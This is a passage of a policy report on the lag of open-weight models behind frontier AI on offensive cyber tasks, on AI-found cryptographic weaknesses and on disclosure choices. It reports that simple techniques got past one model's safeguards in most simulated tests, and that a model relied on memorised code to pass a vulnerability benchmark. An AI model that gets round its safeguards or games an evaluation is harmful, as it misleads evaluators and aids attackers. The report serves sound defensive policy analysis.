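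The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations. That test is generous. When they instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the frontier model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

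The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. AISI did not tune its test setup to the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

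Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, put the model about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag using an Epoch index made up only of hacking tests. The Decoder reports another estimate from Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human.

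| Measured by | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best one on each day | Many general benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models as a group | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests | About 4 months |
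| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | An index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

Counting back from August, NIST's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate puts it level with those of January or February, before that announcement. It is therefore uncertain whether, by August, people could already download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

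### One simulated attack over time

AISI's 32-step test measures only whether a model can complete a long attack without human help. It uses a simulated company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a series of stages, each of which depends on earlier ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network is easier to attack than a well-guarded company's because no defenders watch it and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

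In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, GPT-5.5 had also finished in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Ten attempts are too few to show that the two were equally good, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But OpenAI clearly had the ability too, and it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

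Newer closed models have gone further on this test. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Mythos 5 and that both nearly completed it, apparently measured by average progress over several attempts.

GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was already seven months old. DeepSeek's model cost about $1.19 per attempt, compared with $85 for either Opus model, but cheap attempts don't help much if the model always gets stuck. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because a particular step was too hard or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

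### Single skills spread before complete attacks

Anthropic's researchers think models like Mythos Preview are now openly available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free model, but its comparison was specific enough for others to repeat.

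GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer operations. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. GLM-5.3 also trailed Mythos 5 at building attacks in Z.ai's own unverified figures. It completed 105 tasks in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The two models were almost level at finding and confirming flaws.

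One would expect this gap between single skills and long attacks from the earlier 20-step table. The gap could explain why the two estimates for GLM-5.3 disagree, since each estimate depends on which skills the test covers.

### What smaller models could do with help

The security firm Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller public models, but it picked out the relevant code for them in advance and often added hints about the context. Mythos Preview had searched much larger programs, and working out where to look is a big part of the job. Aisle's result shows that small models can recognise a flaw when given the code that contains it, but not that they would have found it alone.

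Software built around a model can supply some of that help. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported Aisle's claim that its system of AI agents was already outperforming Mythos in several tests.

A test in November had better controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how the Israeli firm A Security ran seven models inside its own four-agent system. The firm planted 14 flaws in each of several new web applications, so no model could have memorised them, and gave every model the same 100 leads to follow. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86%, matching the best closed model in the test. But the test included no Anthropic models, and the leads had already narrowed the search.

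Restricting the best model therefore does little to stop skilled attackers who know where to look and can build a good system around an older model. It does more to stop people who rely on the model for expertise.

### How a capability spreads

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train when it first appears. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the cost after t years is $1 billion divided by $g^t$:

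| Time since the first model | Cost if efficiency improves threefold a year | Cost if it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $760 million | $639 million |
| 6 months | $577 million | $408 million |
| 12 months | $333 million | $167 million |
| 24 months | $111 million | $28 million |

These figures cover the computing power for one successful training run, at constant hardware prices. They leave out salaries and failed experiments.

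Published estimates of g vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), an improvement of about 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a higher estimate of about six times a year.

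Efficiency gains of this size can't fully explain how quickly some developers catch up. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150, with about one eleventh of the estimated training compute. Even if efficiency improved sixfold a year, an elevenfold saving should take about 16 months. Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the real saving may be smaller. The benchmarks may also overstate Kimi's abilities, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models.

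One way for a rival to catch up without repeating all the original research is distillation, which means training on the leading models' answers. Restricting access slows this down, because nobody can collect answers from a model they can't use. Restrictions might also explain why copied skills are uneven. When AISI and CAISI tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, it was well behind the leading American models at building exploits, and The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason. If the public versions of American models refuse to write attacks, a rival can't learn much about writing them from those models' answers.

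Developers also reach the same ability independently, often with help from published research. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that the hacking skills came from further training on longer and more varied tasks. If so, it needed no new pretraining run, and a limit based on perplexity would not have detected the change. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview's skill also came from general improvements, so any company trying to sell a better programming assistant may also make it better at hacking.

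Theft could be much faster. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities at once and avoids the cost of training. The thief has no reason to submit the model to a public benchmark. Estimates of the open-weight lag therefore show roughly when everyone gets a capability, but an intelligence service could have it much sooner.

### Reasons to expect a longer lead

A lack of chips may slow companies trying to catch up. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. The Economist's editorial in Mint said that fewer chips and a crackdown on distillation could delay Chinese companies by "months, or a year at most".

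Benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because open-model developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws hidden in open-source programs, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. But Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily explain the small gap between open and closed models.

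A bigger problem is that public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally than Z.ai and Moonshot do. American companies often test a model for months before release, while the Chinese companies keep raising their scores. Brinton's figures suggested that Anthropic's internal models were about four months ahead of its public ones. Adding an open-weight lag of four to seven months would give Anthropic a total lead of eight to eleven months, though this is only a rough estimate. The extra months don't help outside defenders unless Anthropic gives them access to its internal models.

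The lead could grow if the best models speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast makes this plausible. Epoch AI estimated from about fifteen hacking benchmarks that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A month later, GLM-5.3 matched at least part of that jump.

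So far the evidence for a widening lead is mixed. Epoch's estimate of the general lead has risen only from three months to four, and AISI's estimate of the lead in hacking has fallen. Interconnects adds that if companies need user data to improve their models automatically, the Chinese companies could benefit from releasing their models sooner.

### What three, six or twelve months could achieve

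Restricting a capability helps defenders only if they can repair their systems in the time it gives them, and Project Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than people could check and fix them. Defenders also have little time once a fix is public. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore can't count a flaw as repaired until the fix reaches users.

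A three-month restriction is shorter than every open-weight lag in the table above. It roughly matches the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a software maker before they publish a flaw. The makers of browsers and phones, which install updates automatically, could repair many of their worst flaws in that time. Hospitals and factories often have to test an update before installing it, so many of them would still be exposed.

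A six-month restriction would give these organisations a more realistic chance, and would help small software projects that have few people to check reports. But six months is near the top of the range for how long open-weight models take to catch up, so attackers might already have a comparable model for the last month or two. A government could shorten the restriction if tests showed that an open-weight model had caught up.

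After twelve months, attackers would probably have had an open-weight equivalent for five to eight months. They might not need a data centre to run it, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. By then the restriction would mostly keep the original model from small defenders who could not get approval. Old equipment in power stations and water plants might still be unrepaired, but its owners would need money for replacements more than a longer restriction.

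By the time an open model matches a closed developer's model, the developer will often have a better one. If the developer gives each new model to defenders first, they can keep a head start of a few months, even though no single restriction lasts long. This works only if the developer keeps its lead and defenders can install repairs as fast as new models find flaws.

These periods apply to hacking, and AISI cautions against extending its results to other capabilities. Developing and producing a vaccine can take much longer than fixing software, so a six-month head start on a biological danger might achieve far less.

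## Whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers

Defenders can use a head start only if someone tells them what to fix. But a company that warns every bank and hospital about a weakness also alerts the people who would exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in late 2026, after their unreleased models made discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data secret and verify who sent it.

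Many readers confused two sets of findings. Anthropic published a theoretical result about lattices, which concerns the encryption that is replacing today's. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in older cryptography that still protects much of the internet, and are keeping the details secret.

### The lattice result

Much of today's encryption would fail against a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations very fast. Nobody has built one that large, but replacing encryption takes years, so NIST has been publishing standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers, since 2024. Two of the standards depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

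Anthropic had dealt with an easier case in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped the company find weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and in a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected a system in use, and Anthropic published both. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Publication helped defenders because nobody had to replace anything and NIST avoided adopting a weak scheme.

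The lattice result was more sensitive because it concerned standards companies were already adopting. Anthropic shared it privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Anthropic also gave a draft to the US government.

Rumours spread before Anthropic was ready to publish. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding major cryptographic discoveries. On 29 November, an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of a new panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), he then said that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. By then, people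 had taken the panel's existence as a sign of disaster.

The same day, the cryptocurrency founder Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew about the paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash hides a long random secret well, but anyone can hash likely titles until one matches. By early Monday somebody had recovered the title, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

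In one of the four papers it published that evening, Anthropic described a method by which a quantum computer could in theory solve some of the problems behind the two lattice standards faster than before. The method is faster only for keys (the secret numbers that lock and unlock data) far larger than anyone uses. For real keys, it is much slower than existing methods, which are themselves impractical. The review group estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long.

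Anthropic said the result nevertheless lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. The review group recommended continuing to adopt the new standards and building systems so engineers can quickly swap one method for another.

### The withheld weaknesses

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use, and called them a significant threat. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread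 threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes both statements.

The agencies didn't name the companies or the affected methods. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. For three days, that anonymous remark was the best public evidence of two sets of findings.

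Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 December in the joint statement described at the start of this report. OpenAI's published text adds that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

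| Who | When they learned of the lattice result | When they learned of the withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By 16 November | "In recent months", exact date secret |
| OpenAI | Not established | "In recent months", exact date secret |
| US government | Before 30 November | "Promptly" after the discovery, date secret |
| Outside experts | Several cryptographers on 16 November | Some people at other companies by 2 December |
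| The public | 30 November, with full papers | 2 December that they exist, 5 December who found them |

The public still doesn't know which methods are weak, how weak they are, how the models found the problem or how long the companies have known.

### A week of mixed messages

The two government messages of 2 December are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit widely today may still be urgent if replacing the affected systems takes years. Delay is also dangerous because foreign intelligence services record encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Philip Reiner of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology praises the companies and the government for acting responsibly, but warns that data already stolen is now on "an even tighter clock".

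But the order of the messages made them hard to understand. On Monday Anthropic announced that it had slightly less confidence in the mathematics behind the new standards, and on Wednesday the NSA told people to move to those standards quickly. A reader who didn't know about the withheld weaknesses could easily think the NSA was reacting to Anthropic's papers, which would make its advice seem odd.

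Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice on Wednesday night. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company knew something it couldn't yet share and told people not to ignore or underestimate it, according to The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography for security, fell 10% in a day, although the fall may have had other causes.

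Outsiders tried to infer the secret from the government's advice. The NSA had told operators to find and remove several methods that it doesn't approve for government use, without saying that any of them was broken. Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026) that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took this as a sign that one very common method might be broken. The firm Symbolic Software reviewed the same advice and found no evidence of a practical break in any widely used method.

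People can also learn from what the informed companies do. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, federal agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses, plan to finish about three years before the 2030 deadline. That is a useful warning for a bank that had planned to wait, but it also gives attackers a reason to start looking for the weaknesses.

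### What critics and supporters say about the secrecy

Critics thought Anthropic had kept the lattice result secret for no good reason. The mathematician Elliot Glazer wrote that the result never needed responsible disclosure and that everyone who kept it secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had read a draft, called the research very significant but asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". In The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), he also asked why people like him had to reassure the public that major cryptocurrencies were safe.

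*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) defends the delay. Knodel blames breathless commentary for the panic and wishes everyone had waited for the disclosure. She points out that a correct proof doesn't settle what a result means for security, and that experts need time to work that out.

Knodel is right about the papers, because two weeks is a short time for outsiders to check whether a new method threatens systems in use, and Anthropic couldn't know that publication was harmless until somebody had checked. But Kobeissi's complaint is about reassurance, which Anthropic could have given earlier, once it was confident of the result's limits. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from a short notice that a theoretical paper was coming and that no deployed system was at risk.

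If a company routinely announces that a finding has "no practical effect" when that is true, people will learn to treat its silence as bad news. Anthropic couldn't have said the same about the withheld weaknesses, so reassuring people about the other finding would have drawn attention to its silence about those weaknesses.

Disagreement over the withheld weaknesses is more about who gets to know them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks the researchers should have published openly. He says the current approach makes cryptography a "toxic social game" in which people use flattery to get closer to the secret. The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know have promised to keep quiet. He adds that if they speak, they risk losing access to information about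 the biggest event of their careers.

Soghoian also objects to which agencies are giving the advice. NIST is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, but its only statement came on 3 December, named no methods and was not linked from its home page. The most useful technical advice came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks encryption. People have to take a vague warning on trust, so this was a poor way to divide the work between the two agencies.

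Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, takes a position between these. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially while people need time to assess and repair them. But she wants a clear distinction between delaying disclosure and slowing research. She argues that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and that stopping legitimate research would not stop an adversary. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in encryption, but her argument is standard in her field.

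OpenAI and Anthropic cite her in defence of testing their models on cryptography. She supports the testing and a delay in publishing, but her article gives little support to long secrecy, because she doubts that a few AI companies, or a single country, can contain a mathematical discovery.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer in the review group, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make it trustworthy. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) notes that Anthropic supports NPR financially. If the companies' new safeguards make commercial models refuse to help with attacks on cryptography, independent researchers may find Vaikuntanathan's advice harder to follow, because they will lose a tool that the companies' own staff still have.

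The review group also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had withstood those attempts and how much effort they had spent on each. Engineers choosing a replacement need this information most. It would save an attacker some effort, but much less than a description of a successful method would.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security has an established procedure for this problem, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and they agree on a date to publish, commonly about 90 days away. The maker distributes a fix, and then the researcher publishes the details. If the maker does nothing, the researcher can publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. When a flaw affects many products, a coordinating body may inform all the makers at the same time so that the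 first one to publish a fix doesn't expose the others.

Warning people about a flaw without explaining how to exploit it may keep the method secret only briefly. In July 2008, many companies simultaneously released fixes for a flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Dan Kaminsky, who had found the flaw, asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month. Within two weeks, one of them publicly guessed the main idea, and working attack code followed within days.

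The usual disclosure procedure works badly for cryptographic weaknesses, because no single company owns the mathematics or can issue a fix for it. Thousands of organisations have to find where they use the affected method and replace it without cutting off customers or partners who haven't yet done so. Some equipment that uses the method can't be updated. A 90-day deadline would be far too short, but having no deadline would remove the pressure to act that the procedure relies on.

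Repair also comes too late for some data. If an intelligence service recorded a hospital's encrypted files in 2025, better encryption in 2027 will protect new files but not the copies the service already has.

### When publication favours the defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and the political scientist Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that the conclusions of software security apply to their own field. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can write a fix and send it to millions of machines. Other discoveries may expose problems that have no fix, or one that takes years to spread.

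How much disclosure helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge without publication, and whether they can understand and use it. The benefit to defenders depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to distribute.

These considerations explain most of what Anthropic did in 2026. For HAWK, the solution was to withdraw a scheme that nobody relied on. Attackers cannot use the lattice result, because it would need an impossibly large computer, but researchers can use it to design better standards. For the withheld weaknesses, NIST has published replacements, but distributing them is slow. The best argument for warning people and withholding the method is that defenders can start without it, because the advice is the same whatever the attack looks like.

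Publication would still help defenders. Engineers who can't replace every system at once would know which to replace first, and outside researchers could check whether the danger is larger or smaller than the companies think.

### A worked example

The balance between repair and rediscovery is easier to see with numbers. All the figures here are invented and describe no real weakness. Suppose that a company finds a flaw in a common encryption method and can stay silent, issue a warning without the method, or publish everything. Attackers who don't have the method find it with probability q each month, independently of earlier months. If repair takes T months, the chance that they find it before the repair is finished is

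$$1-(1-q)^T$$

Under silence, organisations replace the old encryption at their normal pace. A warning makes them hurry, but it also tells attackers that there is something to find:

| Choice | Months until repair | Attackers' monthly chance | Chance that attackers get there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 24 | 4% | 62% |
| Warning without the method | 9 | 6% | 43% |
| Full publication | 6 | They have it at once | 100% |

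The warning is the safest option because it shortens the repair by more than half while raising the attackers' monthly chance by only half. Modest changes would reverse this. Silence would be safer if the warning revealed enough to raise the monthly chance above about 10%, or if organisations mostly ignored the warning and took 16 months or more to finish the repair.

Silence also works better when attackers would hardly have looked for the flaw without a warning. Suppose their chance of finding it each month is 1% under silence and 3% after a warning. They then find it before defenders repair it 21% of the time under silence and 24% of the time after a warning, even though the warning still makes the repair much faster.

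Full publication does very badly in the table's last column, which counts only whether attackers get a working method before the repair, not how long they can use it. With these figures, attackers have the method before the repair for an average of nearly 9 months under silence (counting cases in which they never find it as zero), about 2 months after a warning, and 6 months after full publication. By this measure, publication is better than silence. But it also gives the method to every criminal at once, whereas a discovery made in secret may stay with one intelligence service. If the most dangerous attackers already have the method, secrecy doesn't hold them back, and the fastest repair is best.

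The true values for the withheld weaknesses are unknown, but there is some evidence. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so rediscovery is unlikely to be rare. Both used unreleased models, which lowers the chance of rediscovery by outsiders for now. If open-weight models trail Anthropic's internal ones by eight to eleven months, as the rough estimate in the previous section suggests, an attacker might be able to repeat the work some time in 2027. The companies may have a security reason for withholding the dates of discovery, but without them nobody else can estimate how much of the head start is left.

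Theft adds to the attackers' chance, because a written method is much easier to steal than to rediscover.

The repair time depends partly on whether people believe the warning. Several outside cryptographers saw Anthropic's lattice result two weeks early, and the review group published its own assessment on the same day as the papers. No such group has published an assessment of the withheld weaknesses, so everyone else has to rely on the word of two companies and the government. Some organisations may take the next warning less seriously after a week in which a frightening rumour turned out to be about an impractical attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. False alarms like that could easily delay repairs by months.

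### Three precedents

Scientists and governments have argued over dangerous knowledge before, and they have given the decision to different people.

In the late 1970s, academic researchers began publishing strong cryptography, which until then had largely been developed by intelligence agencies. The NSA feared that foreign governments would use their work. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the researchers made the final decision. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraint unnecessary. The NSA objected to few papers, so it is hard to tell whether the system prevented any harm. Open research went on to produce much of the cryptography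 that now protects the internet.

In March 1979, the US government sued to stop The Progressive, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on a law that treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out, and a judge blocked publication. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that November. The court order had delayed publication of the information by about six months, and the lawsuit had made the article famous.

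In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the teams and the journals Science and Nature to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. Officials looked for a practical way to share the details only with scientists and health agencies that needed them, but found none.

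In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and new information about the risks and benefits, and reversed its advice. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June. Influenza researchers had also paused this kind of experiment for about a year, much longer than the papers were delayed.

| Case | Who decided | How long the secrecy lasted | What ended it |
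|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | The authors, after optional NSA review | Usually just the time for review | The authors published |
| The Progressive, 1979 | A federal judge, at the government's request | About six months | Someone else published similar information |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Authors and journals, on a board's advice | About six months after the board's first advice | The board changed its mind |
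| Withheld cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Two companies, in consultation with the US government | Continuing | – |

The handling of the withheld weaknesses most resembles the 1981 system, since private researchers consulted the government and, as far as the public knows, kept the final decision. But in 1981 many independent academics were working on the same problems and could publish what they found. In 2026 two companies have the models, and most of the outside experts they or the government have briefed apparently can't speak publicly.

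Secrecy failed in the Progressive case because other people could assemble the same facts, and Goldwasser expects it to fail in mathematics for the same reason. The government learned from the letter in the Wisconsin newspaper that its secret was out. But an attacker who repeats the companies' work has no reason to announce it, so their secret could be out without their knowing.

The biosecurity board was outside the research teams, explained its advice in public and could revise it when the facts changed. Nobody has set up a similar group for the 2026 findings. The Cryptography Incident Review Group might be able to fill that role if the companies and the government showed it the methods and let it say in public whether secrecy was still justified. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing the methods and didn't say who would decide when publication was safe.

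## Which countries have a say

In their joint statement about the withheld cryptographic weaknesses, OpenAI and Anthropic name only the US government as one they told and consulted, but people all over the world rely on the affected methods. Most of the leading developers are American, and an attack that one of their models makes possible could hit a hospital in Kenya or a bank in Japan. When Anthropic chooses its partners or the US government issues an order, the decision affects people in those countries, who had no vote in it.

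Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) makes this complaint on behalf of Africa and the wider Global South. Most of these countries use frontier models but don't produce them, and the article argues that they may still bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud and cyberattacks.

### Foreign access to Mythos

All 11 launch partners in Project Glasswing were American organisations. Nine days after the launch, PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* reported that officials and bankers in other countries feared they would learn less about the model than their American counterparts. According to Index.vn, the European Central Bank asked banks to review their defences, and Canada's finance minister compared the threat to a closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. Canada was not among the countries known to have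 had early access.

Britain was better placed because it already had a government body, the AI Security Institute, that could test frontier models. The institute examined Mythos Preview early and published its results, so other countries had a source besides Anthropic's account. However, it depended on Anthropic's consent and could not stop a release.

Anthropic wanted to give more foreign organisations access to Mythos. In late April a White House official said the administration opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The official cited the risk of misuse and a fear that new users would take computing power from the federal government, including the NSA. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access* adds that the plan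 included organisations in Japan.

Japan then secured a promise of access through Washington. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo and said on 15 May that the country would receive the model within two weeks. PixelMind AI's *Japan's Megabanks Get Anthropic's Claude Mythos After US Treasury Brokers Sovereign Access* calls Japan the first foreign government cleared for the model, which overlooks the British institute. It doesn't make clear whether banks or officials would run the model.

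In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, still only for cybersecurity work. Ten days later, the export-control order stopped all foreign use of Mythos 5. Some American organisations regained access to the model at least four days before any foreign organisation could.

### When allies heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

Britain is the only ally that has publicly described how it learned of the withheld weaknesses. Its National Cyber Security Centre heard about them from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. He said questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Martin does not say when the centre was told.

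Deutschlandfunk's *Computersicherheit* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, attributed its call for faster migration to recent publications by AI companies and US agencies. Those publications were available to anyone, though the BSI may also have had a private briefing. Canada belongs to the same intelligence-sharing alliance as Britain and the United States, so it may have heard the same way, but no public source establishes whether or when it did.

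The European Commission's public and private positions seem to differ. *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (Bangla Mirror News, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman said on 3 December that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment. But *Amerikanci drže Evropsku uniju "u mraku"* (Kurir), relaying Politico, says European officials had to judge the risk and calm the public without reliable information. The Commission was in effect endorsing an assessment it could not check. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europe to get the important details late, which he called very problematic.

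Each government sets its own deadlines for replacing old encryption. Britain knew of the discovery through its own channel and kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems to new encryption by the end of 2030. The EU has the same target for critical infrastructure. The BSI warned that further advances might shorten such timetables considerably, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. A government that doesn't know which methods are weak can't judge whether 2030 is soon enough.

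The US government may also have influenced what the companies research. KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) relays reports in the New York Times and Financial Times that the NSA, before its public warning, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. When the article was published on 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. In their statement the next day, the companies didn't mention such a request, but they defended continued testing.

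### Why the United States might decide

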